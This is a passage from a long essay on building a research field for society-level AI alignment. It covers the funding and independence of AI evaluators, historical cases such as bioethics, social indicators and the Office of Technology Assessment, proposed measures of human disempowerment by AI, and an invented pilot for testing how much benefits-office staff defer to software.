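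In a further reply in ProMarket, Feltri pointed out that Milgrom had been a partner of Cramton and another auction designer, Lawrence Ausubel, until 2010. Milgrom had left to avoid ties to people who might be on the other side. This speaks well of him, but it also shows how few people both sides had to choose from. *Experience of Peter Cramton Advising Bidders in Spectrum Auctions* advertises a record that benefits bidders rather than taxpayers, since it says his clients generally paid less than other bidders in the same auction.

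Outsiders struggle to check such work. Digitopoly's *The Market Design Community and the Broadcast Incentive Auction* (2020), a defence of the designers, compares moving stations to new channels with solving a Sudoku of 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns. According to another critical article in ProMarket, Roth has described the market designer's role as "whispering in the ears of princes". If only a few dozen people can follow the designers' advice, the client needs advisers who work for nobody else.

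### Who pays to test AI models

There is already a market for AI evaluation, and part of it works like ordinary consulting. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives the example of Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that tests AI systems for its clients. The firm's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and omit things such as how often a model creates security flaws in software. A client that plans to use the software has good reason to pay for that information.

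Testing for disasters depends much more on philanthropy. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. It takes no money from AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows similar funding for that research group, which measures AI progress and received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

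The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the auditors' customers. They are not METR's customers, but METR depends on the companies for access to their models and a significant amount of free use. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed this access among the organisation's conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. At the time, METR was also open to donations from some employees of AI companies, but it now refuses donations from employees of leading developers.

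Companies have begun to give outside evaluators access earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the terms fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

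In September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published conditions for such arrangements in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), rules out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, or that have other significant business with those companies. It also rules out payment that depends on the findings, but not an ordinary fee.

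Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's members share donors and staff with the industry and with charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he finds that the employment check in the Forum's detailed standard misses past consulting and pending job offers. Future access is the hardest gap to close, because an evaluator who hopes to come back next year has a reason to be lenient this year, even with no payment and full disclosure.

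This is hard to avoid in a small field. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that their research community has always been close-knit and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to judging models. They are probably right about the expertise, as the FCC was when it chose Milgrom. But the FCC could compel bidders to follow its rules, whereas an AI company can decline to renew the invitation. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but depends entirely on their goodwill.

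All these evaluators study models or the companies that build them. Nobody has hired them to find out whether a ministry or a bank still responds to people after it installs one.

### Who would buy society-level alignment

An AI company could act on such a study by changing its product. It might make software for officials ask them for a reason before showing its recommendation, or warn an office when staff approve everything they see. These features would slow the customer down, though, and a competitor could leave them out. Anthropic's research fund pays for research on the economy, but the company has not committed to redesigning anything based on the results.

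Governments have a more selfish reason to care, because a benefits office that can no longer work without its supplier's software will pay whatever the supplier asks at the next renewal. Before signing, the office could decide how many trained officials to keep, or require the supplier to hand over records that another company could use. An analyst could test how much the office depends on the software by having staff decide a sample of cases without it. Governments pay for inquiries once automation has failed. An Australian royal commission reported on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, three years after the government abandoned it. Governments seldom commission the same scrutiny beforehand, and METR's contract with the European AI Office concerns a different risk, losing control of models.

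Insurers can change behaviour by charging more or refusing cover. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped pay for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings they had insured. They could count the fires and the claims. An insurer might pay for research on wrongful refusals by automated systems, since the people refused can sue the company responsible. Insurers can't price a gradual loss of public influence, because it has no date, claimant or sum insured.

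Unions must decide what to demand before an employer introduces AI, and whether to accept money for jobs that will disappear. German law has already created a buyer for advice on this in the works council, which employees elect to represent them in a firm. Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess an AI system. The employer pays, but it and the council must agree on the terms. This is probably the closest existing market to society-level alignment, because the client's purpose is to preserve people's influence over an institution. However, it covers one workplace at a time, and there is no common measure for comparing the experts.

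Pension funds own small pieces of thousands of companies and depend on contributions from wages. A fund could vote against directors who automate without keeping humans in charge of important decisions. It would first need to know whether doing so would protect its members or only lower its returns, because it also profits when companies it owns spend less on wages. Funds have shown some interest in disclosure. In 2024, more than a third of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI. But requesting a report costs a shareholder almost nothing, and few funds would pay for several years of research that every other shareholder could use for free.

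From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers, which should bring auditors new clients. Auditors would use a measure of human influence if a law or professional standard named it, because they would then need it to decide whether to sign off. In 2023, New York City began enforcing a narrower law that requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio is 0.8. This calculation is easy to learn, but employers had wide discretion over whether the law covered them, and researchers who looked at 391 employers found only 18 published audits.

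The common obstacle is that the total benefit would be large but each buyer's share would be tiny. Suppose a reliable test of whether public offices still answer to citizens cost $10 million to develop and was worth $1 to each of 300 million people. The test would be worth 30 times its cost, but no citizen would pay more than $1 for it, and each would benefit whether or not they paid. A ministry or a union might value the test at $100,000, far too little to develop it alone, and would rather wait for someone else to fund it.

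The benefits of a good spectrum auction were widely spread too, since millions of people gained from cheaper calls. The difference in 1993 was that Congress gave one agency the job and a deadline, and the bidders had so much at stake that an economist's fee was trivial. *An Insider's View of FCC Spectrum Auctions* concludes that even programmes that increase efficiency need a constituency. A law could create one for society-level alignment by requiring a benefits office to prove, before renewing a software contract, that its staff could still decide cases without the software. The office would then have to hire someone who could test this, and the supplier would hire someone to dispute the results.

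## Whether these conditions create fields, tested on cases that failed

Anyone who studies epidemiology, environmental science and market design to learn how fields form is looking only at successes. Suppose 100 subjects each had a generous funder and three became fields. Someone who examined only those three would find a funder every time and might conclude that funders create fields, although the other 97 subjects also had funders and did not become fields.

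Conditions such as funding can also arrive after a field has shown promise, and later look like the cause of its growth. A project at Linköping University followed 22 research areas in the life sciences in Germany, Britain and the United States from 1750 into the twentieth century. Money, attention and prestige went to the areas where competition for academic jobs was already fiercest.

Failures help correct for this, though only prominent ones leave enough records to study. The most useful cases are subjects where one part grew while another declined, or where the same idea did well in one country and badly in another. These comparisons hold constant many factors that differ between cases such as cholera and radio licences.

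### Bioethics

For most of the twentieth century, Americans assumed that doctors were the authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that most doctors regarded as a distraction from medicine. Scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study raised more questions. Theologians and philosophers began to work on these questions full-time and called themselves bioethicists.

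Foundations paid for much of the early work. The Hastings Center opened in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, John D. Rockefeller III and others. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

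The government soon needed experts. In 1974 Congress created a commission to set out principles for research on human subjects, and Tom Beauchamp of the Georgetown institute became the main author of its Belmont Report (1978). The following year he and James Childress published a textbook built on four principles: respect for patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Doctors had written no textbooks for such a course, so teachers used the bioethicists' book.

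Hospitals changed even faster. A 1983 survey found ethics committees in only 4.3% of larger hospitals. A presidential commission published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985 the figure was 60%.

European countries had the same machines and the same dilemmas, but bioethicists there gained much less authority. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, attributes the difference to the American Medical Association. From 1903 until the 1970s it left each doctor to interpret the profession's principles, so judges and legislators had no authoritative body to ask. British and Dutch medical societies had kept the role of interpreting those principles. Dutch doctors negotiated the rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and bioethicists played no major part.

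This suggests that new technology and scandal were not enough, and that bioethics also needed an official question that the established profession had declined to answer. The comparison is imperfect, because American foundations may also have been more generous. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he says it is hard to be sure. He also thinks they "got lucky" that their early efforts had such a revolutionary effect.

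Bioethics also avoided measurement, the hardest part of building a technical field. Two ethics committees can apply the same four principles to the same patient and disagree, and neither can show that the other made a mistake. This approach was good enough for a hospital that needed a defensible decision quickly, but a government could not use it to determine whether citizens had more or less influence than ten years earlier.

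### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Philanthropists have kept cryonics and molecular nanotechnology going, but neither has attracted many scientists. Cryonics means storing people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people by 2015, roughly half a century after the practice began. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal, popularised in a 1986 book, to build almost any stable structure using tiny machines that bond individual atoms together.

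Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of both ideas had made similar mistakes. They sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, cryobiologists in one case and chemists in the other. Those scientists were the people most likely to supply recruits and referees, but they resented the attention the advocates received and often wrongly assumed that it had brought in a lot of money. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds, kept them out of professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

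In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Officials largely excluded Drexler and favoured work that looked more feasible in the neighbouring fields of chemistry and materials science. That same month *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange in which Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that no mechanical fingers could place atoms with the control Drexler's machines required. Chemists had laboratories and students and intended to keep their subject, whereas American doctors had left medical ethics to others.

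The quarrels may well have made little difference. Muehlhauser concedes that the weakness of the central claims might fully explain the failures, since nobody has revived a frozen person or built one of Drexler's machines. Even a rude inventor would have found customers quickly with a working machine. These cases are therefore weak evidence about tactics, but they show that patrons can sustain work on a subject for decades without bringing it any closer to a result that outsiders can check.

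### Social indicators

The movement for social indicators is a closer parallel to society-level AI alignment, because its supporters also wanted to measure how well a whole society was serving its people. It began in the early 1960s, when NASA sponsored a study of how its work was affecting American society and the researchers found that they lacked the data to tell. In 1966 one of them, Raymond Bauer of Harvard, published *Social Indicators*, a collection that called for regular social statistics to match the economic ones.

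One contributor, Albert Biderman, searched two standard government compilations for figures relevant to 81 national goals that a presidential commission had set in 1960. He found figures for only 59% of the goals. *Social Indicators*, a briefing for Congress (Knezo 1973), reports that statistics covered all ten goals for health and all nine for economic growth, but only three of the 13 for the arts, science and technology. The democratic process was also poorly covered.

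The government also knew little about its own programmes. Joseph Califano, formerly President Johnson's domestic policy adviser, recalled that in 1965 the welfare department did not know who was on welfare. Almost two years later, it established that of 7.3 million recipients, 3.5 million were children and only about 50,000 were men who might be able to work.

Senator Walter Mondale proposed a Council of Social Advisers, modelled on the Council of Economic Advisers that Congress created in 1946. It would have had three eminent social analysts and a staff of young social scientists, as Mondale explains in *Social Advisers, Social Accounting, and the Presidency*. The president would have had to report every year on education, health and housing, as well as alienation, political participation and social mobility. *Closing the Domestic Intelligence Gap*, a history of the proposal, calls it the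 most ambitious attempt in the second half of the twentieth century to raise the standing of the social sciences in American government.

The Senate passed versions of the bill in September 1970 and July 1972, but the House never acted on them. The Johnson and Nixon administrations both said they wanted better social reporting but opposed creating a new body to do it. In July 1969, three days after his budget office testified against the bill, Nixon set up a small research staff on national goals inside the White House. The White House disbanded the staff after it published one report, which the *New York Times* criticised for containing neither goals nor priorities.

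Some of the most effective opponents were social scientists. According to *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* (Cobb and Rixford, 1998), Eleanor Sheldon, who led the Social Science Research Council from 1972, argued that social goals were vaguer than economic ones, that researchers understood social problems less well, and that they had no theory comparable to economic theory. She concluded that they should gather descriptive data first. She opposed Mondale's council as premature, and her organisation opposed even an annual social report.

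Mondale replied that waiting had drawbacks. Social scientists had studied conditions in Watts, Detroit and Newark before the riots of the 1960s, but their findings had stayed in academic journals. He thought a council would have brought those findings to people who could act on them.

Sheldon had a strong scientific case. When Congress created the Council of Economic Advisers, economists already had national income accounts, which add up very different activities in dollars. But she overestimated how long others would wait. The National Science Foundation expected to spend almost $5 million on social indicators in the 1973 fiscal year, and it gave Sheldon's organisation nearly $200,000 for a coordinating centre. Yet in November 1971 one of the foundation's officials, Murray Aborn, had already warned researchers that progress was slower than expected and that they could lose their separate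 funding.

The federal government published three large volumes of social indicators between 1974 and 1981. Cobb and Rixford write that political pressure reduced them to charts without interpretation. In July 1975 Caplan and Barton surveyed 270 senior federal officials and found that no more than 4% had used the first volume in their work. Over a third reported using social statistics from other sources to make policy. Officials evidently wanted figures that bore on decisions they had to make, and a general description of society provided few of these.

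The social indicators movement had effectively ended in Washington by the early 1980s. Cobb and Rixford list several explanations, including economic anxiety, a conservative turn in politics and the lack of a common unit like money. Researchers also had no agreed way to decide whether a trend was good or bad.

Surveys of crime victims fared much better. Police statistics include only the crimes that police know about, so the figures can rise just because people report more of them. In the mid-1960s a presidential commission on crime surveyed samples of people about crimes they had suffered. Such surveys generally found at least twice as much crime as the police had recorded. The government began a national survey in 1972 and still runs it. People can usually say whether someone has burgled their home, and officials who dealt with crime had an obvious use for the total.

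Sweden succeeded with a broader set of measures. In 1965 a government committee asked what information the public would need to discuss low incomes and social policy. Researchers responded with a national survey in 1968 that covered nine areas of life, including health, housing, work and "political resources". To measure political resources, they asked whether people voted, belonged to unions or parties, and could file a complaint against an official decision. They didn't combine the results into one score, so they never needed the common unit that the Americans lacked. The government also intended to act on the answers. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands also made social reports routine. Cobb and Rixford credit these countries' welfare policies, interventionist governments and innovative statistical agencies.

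### The Office of Technology Assessment

While Mondale's bill was failing, Congress created its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment. Emilio Daddario, a congressman from Connecticut, had argued since 1967 that members needed independent advice on the consequences of new technologies. A law of October 1972 established the office, which opened in 1974 with Daddario as director. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it.

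A committee would ask for a study of a question such as whether lie detectors work. If the governing board approved, a few staff members recruited a panel of outside experts and interested parties, commissioned papers and sent drafts to many reviewers. The final report set out options for Congress and the likely effects of each, but did not recommend one. The 1983 report on lie detectors found little scientific support for general screening of job applicants and employees. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from such screening.

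The Office of Technology Assessment had about 200 staff at its largest and produced about 750 reports and papers. It met more of the conditions than epidemiology did in 1850, since it had a founding law, permanent scientists, public money and a client, but Congress still closed it in September 1995.

Republicans had won both chambers the previous November and wanted to cut Congress's own spending first. The office cost about $22 million a year, less than 1% of the legislative branch's budget. Some Republicans considered it biased, partly because of its reports on Reagan's planned missile shield. In one of them, published in 1988, the office warned that the system might fail catastrophically the first time it was used. Members also complained that a major study often took 18 months or more, by which time they might already have voted. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led an unsuccessful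 campaign to save the office.

The law that created the office did not require anyone to use it. Opponents of the Alaska pipeline could sue because the government had not written a proper impact statement, but nobody could sue Congress for voting without a technology assessment. The office also depended on a single client, Congress. When Democrats lost all the committee chairmanships in January 1995, the office lost many of the people who had commissioned its work. Its refusal to make recommendations had helped it survive earlier disputes, but also gave few members a strong reason to defend it.

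Most of its work did not grow into a technical field either. Its studies covered subjects as different as lie detectors, wetlands and satellites, and the staff had no measure they could use across them. They could, however, teach a fair procedure for consulting experts. European parliaments copied it, with offices in France from 1983, Britain from 1989 and Germany from 1990. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, took up technology assessment in 2002 and expanded the work in 2019.

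Health was the exception. A 1978 report from the office's health programme cited an estimate that controlled trials had shown only 10% to 20% of medical procedures to be effective. A 1980 report examined cost-effectiveness analysis, which health economists were then developing. They measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, where a year of full health counts as one and a year of poorer health as less. A $30,000 treatment that gives a patient four extra years at half of full health provides two adjusted years, at $15,000 each.

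An analyst can do the same calculation for a hip replacement or a cancer drug. People dispute how much a year of poor health should count, but they can see how much a different weight would change the result. Health services and insurers must keep deciding what to pay for, so many of them wanted this work. Health technology assessment gained a journal in 1985, and later national agencies and university courses. It survived the closure because it had a common measure and many clients outside Congress.

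### A theory of intellectual movements

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat a new research programme as something like a political movement. By their definition, its members work together on ideas that other scholars resist. They studied both failures and successes. They propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when prominent scholars are dissatisfied with the main ideas of the day. It is more likely to succeed if it has jobs, money and prestige to offer, and if its members regularly meet potential recruits in places such as departments and laboratories. Members must also describe their ideas in a way that appeals to people already in the field.

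Law and economics met all of these conditions. It had famous economists, foundation money, summer courses and law schools that already wanted more social science. The failures of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology also fit, because their advocates had few academic posts to offer and alienated the scientists they needed. Bioethics fits less well. It had money and places to recruit, but its founders had little standing in medicine, and it owed much of its influence to judges and legislators.

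Frickel and Gross's theory explains the social indicators movement least well. The movement had professors at leading universities, federal grants, a research centre and, from 1974, its own journal. It did well within universities, and the journal had published almost 3,700 articles by the mid-2010s. But it failed to get the council and the annual report it wanted from Congress. The theory explains how scholars persuade other scholars, and legislators decide for different reasons. The theory does not apply to the Office of Technology Assessment, because the office was not challenging an academic orthodoxy.

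*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a commentary on the blog Understanding Society, objects that Frickel and Gross's propositions are useful generalisations rather than a general theory. Frickel and Gross say researchers must specify how outside conditions shape a movement, but the commentary finds few concrete mechanisms in their discussion. The mechanism is fairly clear in bioethics, where a court or commission needed an answer that the usual experts didn't have.

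In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel said that the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. He thinks ideas succeed because their supporters organise. This may explain why a sound idea can be neglected for decades, but it cannot tell us whether cryonics stalled because scientists were hostile or because the procedure does not work. Frickel also acknowledged the limits of case studies and hoped to collect systematic data on many movements over long periods. Until someone collects such data, we cannot know how often subjects with money and official support fail.

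### Which condition came first

Economic research institutes are an unusually clear case of an organisation and its clients arriving before a new method. Before the 1920s, journalists and civil servants did most of the describing and forecasting of the economy. Then governments and groups across the political spectrum wanted to manage the economy and supported new institutes, beginning with the National Bureau of Economic Research in New York in 1920. Reichmann, in *Institutionalizing Scientific Knowledge*, found that the institutes at first used the same data, tools and thin theory as their predecessors, but organised the work differently, with academic contacts, journals and students.

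A better method came in 1938, when Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns of the National Bureau of Economic Research published a list of statistics that tended to turn upwards before or with the rest of the economy. The US Treasury had asked the Bureau in 1937 how to recognise the end of a recession. The Bureau had kept people working on the problem for 18 years. Unlike researchers studying social well-being, they could measure prices, output and employment from the beginning.

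The table gives approximate dates for this and other cases. A usable method here means one that a stranger could learn and apply to the problem.

| Subject | Condition that came first | Usable method | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of epidemics in England | Data: registration act, 1836 | Snow's comparison of water companies, 1854 | 18 |
| Forecasting economic cycles | Organisation and political clients, 1920 | Mitchell and Burns's indicators, 1938 | 18 |
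| Matching American doctors to hospitals | Clients: competing hospitals, 1940s | National clearing house, 1952 | About 10 |
| Spectrum auctions | Funder: early grant for laboratory economics, 1976 | First auction, 1994 | 18 |
| Environmental forecasts of warm water from power plants | Legal mandate, 1970 | Reviews that changed plant designs, early 1970s | About 3 |
| Environmental forecasts for whole ecosystems | Legal mandate, 1970 | None that Carpenter trusted in 1976 | More than 6 |
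| Bioethics | Funders, 1969 | Textbook of four principles, 1979 | 10 |
| Surveys of crime victims | Client: presidential commission, 1965 | National survey, 1972 | 7 |
| Overall social well-being in the United States | Funder: NASA, early 1960s | None agreed by 1981 | About 20 |
| Technology assessment, apart from health | Mandate, agency and client, 1972 | A procedure, but no common measure by 1995 | More than 23 |
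| Cryonics | Patrons, 1960s | None | About 60 |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Patrons, 1980s | None | About 40 |

The three gaps of 18 years are a coincidence that would disappear with different starting dates. For example, William Vickrey published an important analysis of auctions in 1961, 32 years before Congress created the most famous application of auction theory. Hospitals, by contrast, had a working match ten years before Gale and Shapley published the theory behind it.

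No single condition has to come first, since data, funders, clients and a law each did in at least one case. Technology assessment had several conditions at once and still did not develop a method. The quickest successes all addressed a narrow question about something people could observe, such as a burglary or the temperature of a river. The same law produced useful forecasts of warm water and poor forecasts of ecosystems, so the mandate cannot explain the difference.

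Whether the theory or the client comes first does affect what can go wrong. A theory can go unused for 30 years and still work when a client arrives. The FCC turned auction theory into an auction in less than 12 months. A client without a method may settle for paperwork, as many agencies did with impact statements, or stop paying. The quality of the work did not determine which subjects survived. Ecologists kept their jobs despite weak forecasts because courts enforced the law requiring impact statements. The Office of Technology Assessment produced some good reports, but it closed because Congress did not need them.

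Waiting also has risks. Sheldon's colleagues wanted to get the science right before advising anyone, and by the time they had better data, the politicians who wanted a council had moved on. Auction theorists were luckier, because radio spectrum became more valuable while they waited.

### Starting with neither a measure nor a client

A subject can begin without either. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes how new specialties typically form. Researchers in several places start working on similar problems without knowing of one another and publish in scattered journals. They gradually discover their shared interest, form close networks and argue until they largely agree on definitions and methods. This can happen with ordinary academic salaries and a few conferences.

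Progress beyond that stage is harder. Every subject in the table that reached a usable method already had something to measure or someone who needed an answer. Bioethics is the most encouraging precedent for society-level AI alignment, because in 1969 it had no measure and little official demand, yet by 1974 Congress had created a commission that needed its experts. But bioethicists could discuss a particular patient or experiment, and the public could see who had suffered. A slow loss of influence over institutions rarely produces such a case, although a scandal over an automated benefits system might.

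Even then, the work might go to existing groups rather than a new field. Bioethicists filled a gap that American doctors had left, but chemists were ready to take the money for nanotechnology. Auditors, economists and companies that test AI models would already be offering their services to a government that suddenly wanted to know whether its offices still answered to citizens. They have staff and methods, and a minister who needs an answer quickly may not ask whether those methods were designed for a different question.

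## What field-builders could supply first for society-level AI alignment

A minister who has to respond quickly to a scandal will use whatever method is ready. Field-builders can prepare that method, though they can't cause the scandal or pass the law that follows. A foundation with $5 million to spend on society-level AI alignment and no official powers could try to establish a measure of human influence over one institution, or run a paid pilot with one public office or firm. It could set up a data intermediary, an organisation that passes records from AI companies to researchers. It could also pay for fellowships and a course, or draft a model impact statement for legislatures to adopt.

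Field-builders can use four tests to choose between these options. The project should be cheap, because $5 million would not sustain a large organisation for long. It should produce a result within about two years, while the software it studies is still in use and its funder is still interested. A private body should be able to do it without waiting for a new law. It should also make the other conditions easier to get, such as a mandate or a paying client. This last test matters most, because a cheap, quick project does little for a field if it leads to nothing else.

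Most of the options depend on having a measure. Fellows need a method to learn, and an impact statement needs a quantity to forecast.

### Measures that researchers have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues made measurement one of their research priorities. In May 2025 one of them, Raymond Douglas, published a longer list of projects, including histories of how the British aristocracy lost its influence, simulations of hundreds of interacting AI agents, and benchmarks for how well AI systems work with people. Douglas thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of these in 10 to 20 hours, and he offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans sent to him.

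Douglas most wanted to work on finding indicators of gradual disempowerment. Someone would have to choose a representative set, work out how to forecast it and allow for important things that nobody can measure. Governments would also have to understand the indicators, although some governments may have reasons to reduce their citizens' influence.

One attempt, the Gradual Disempowerment Index, has no published numbers. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting website Metaculus, and others were trying to make it. Duvenaud called the task very hard because showing that people can no longer advocate for their interests requires defining what a group wants and what would have happened otherwise. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI and threats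 to American democracy.

The democracy index shows that a private body can build such a measure cheaply. A group of political scientists chose 39 indicators, and Metaculus added a $10,000 prize pool to reward accurate forecasts. One question is whether a political party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* explains that the index rises when forecasters think such events have become more likely. Anyone can check whether a candidate was on the ballot, but it would be much harder to settle whether citizens had lost influence over the tax office.

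Moon and Boudreaux (2026) start from mathematics in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, where they count the groups that can carry a decision. On a committee of three that decides by majority, any two members can carry a vote, so there are three smallest winning groups. If an AI system takes one seat, one of those groups is still entirely human, but if AI systems take two seats, they can outvote the remaining person. Moon and Boudreaux track the size of the smallest winning groups, who belongs to them and how they are distributed.

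These numbers are easy to compute from an organisation's rules, but the rules may not show who really decides. If an official must sign every decision and may overrule the software, then on paper she alone controls the outcome, even if she signs without reading. Moon and Boudreaux recognise the related problem that AI can control which options people see. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the work published by the American research organisation RAND, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. RAND is now developing "agency audits" based on the model.

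Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, comes closer to what happens at the official's desk. The model follows ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

In Oberman's model, η is how strongly each piece of advice builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.025, someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice in 59% of her behaviour after ten rounds, and the share levels off at 80%. In one example, an AI rewarded for approval has no incentive to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, so a safety check on short sessions would miss the problem. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own, and Oberman has not yet tested it on real users.

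Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, add skill loss, assuming that people forget what they stop practising. Several other projects track how far AI has spread or who holds power over it. They include *The Agentic Economy* (2026), the website *Tracking AI Influence*, and a proposal by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues in *The AI Power Disparity Index*. AHA Labs' *AI for Human Agency* describes a small project to build monitoring tools for organisations, with the lack of reliable metrics as the bottleneck.

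| Proposal | What it would measure | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual Disempowerment Index | How much agency people are losing over time | In preparation in August 2025; not on Metaculus's list in July 2026 |
| Moon and Boudreaux's metrics | Which groups of people and AI systems can carry a decision | Formal model; audits in development |
| Oberman's ε | Share of a person's behaviour that follows AI advice | Proofs and a worked example |
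| Park and colleagues' model | Human capability and how much people delegate | Calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation |
| AI Power Disparity Index | How power shifts among groups with a stake in AI | Design for a composite index |
| *The Agentic Economy* | AI investment, adoption by firms, robots, energy use and jobs | Calculated from public statistics |
| *Tracking AI Influence* | Existing indicators for the economy, culture and the state | Working website |
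| AHA Labs | Disempowerment in high-stakes decisions | Early project |

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that measures of AI adoption rarely distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may still be getting exactly the software they want. The post suggests testing people who are supposed to supervise AI by sending them cases they should flag and counting how many they miss. This is the most practical idea because a single office could start next month.

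### A benefits office, worked through

American food aid is a realistic setting for such a test. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that looks for problems in food-aid cases, and WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) describes similar plans in Florida. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6% or higher will eventually have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of the benefits themselves, so a state that hands out $2 billion a year could owe $300 million. The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year.

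In this invented example, an office handles 100,000 applications a year. Software reads each file and recommends approval or refusal, and an official makes the final decision. Officials overrule the software in 2% of cases, but that figure alone can't show how carefully they check its recommendations.

To find out, the office hides the software's recommendation in 1,000 randomly chosen cases each quarter. Officials disagree with the hidden recommendation in 12% of these cases, but with only 2% of the recommendations they can see. Seeing the recommendation removes ten of every 12 disagreements, or 83%. Under Oberman's assumptions this is an estimate of ε, and with 1,000 cases the true figure probably lies between 80% and 86%.

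A high figure might be harmless, since the officials could be right to trust the software. So an outside examiner also writes 400 imaginary files in which the recommendation is plainly wrong. In one of them, the software refuses a man for not sending a payslip that is in his file. Officials see the recommendation in half of the files, chosen at random, and catch 60 of the 200 errors, or 30%. In the other half they decide without it and get 160 of 200 right, or 80%. They still know how to do the job, but defer to the software when they can see its answer. If they had scored 30% both times, they would have lost the skill or never had it, and hiding the recommendation would not help.

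Both tests concern officials, whereas society-level alignment is about whether the institution responds to the public. The office therefore also records how quickly it applies rule changes made by its elected council. When the council raised the income limit before the office had the software, 95% of decisions followed the new rule within 15 days. Reaching that share now takes 90 days, because the supplier updates the software once a quarter. An office can do well on this measure and poorly on the tests of its officials. If its officials approve everything they see, it could still apply a new rule overnight, and would then be more responsive to voters than a slow office with careful officials.

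| What the office records | Invented result | What it can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the software, with its recommendation visible and hidden | 2% and 12%, so 83% of disagreements disappear | Make officials record their own view before they see the recommendation |
| Correct decisions on planted files, with the recommendation visible and hidden | 30% and 80% | The same; retrain officials if the second figure falls |
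| Days until 95% of decisions follow a new rule, before and after the software | 15 and 90 | Make faster updates a condition of renewing the contract |

The office would keep the case files, and its contract would require the supplier to hand over every recommendation and the version of the software that made it. A university or the county's auditor would choose the random cases, keep the list of planted files secret and publish the counts without names. The head of the office could change how recommendations are shown to officials, and the council could refuse to renew the contract. The supplier could dispute the results using the same records. Contracts could establish all of these arrangements, subject to privacy law.

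Researchers working independently could calculate the same rates from these records, and offices with the same rules could share planted files and compare results. But with only 200 files per quarter, a change of less than about nine percentage points in the share of errors caught could easily be chance.

### Which move to make first

A pilot like this is the best first step. Three researchers at $150,000 each would cost $450,000 a year. If each case with a hidden recommendation took an official 20 extra minutes and each planted file took half an hour, the office would need about 2,100 hours of staff time a year, or roughly $107,000 at $50 an hour. The total is about $560,000 a year, so $5 million could support three such offices for almost three years. The other costs in the table are rougher guesses.

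| Rank | First move | Cost | Time to a first result | Possible without a new law? | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid pilot with one office | About $560,000 a year | One year | Yes, if the office agrees | Finding clients, getting data and teaching a method |
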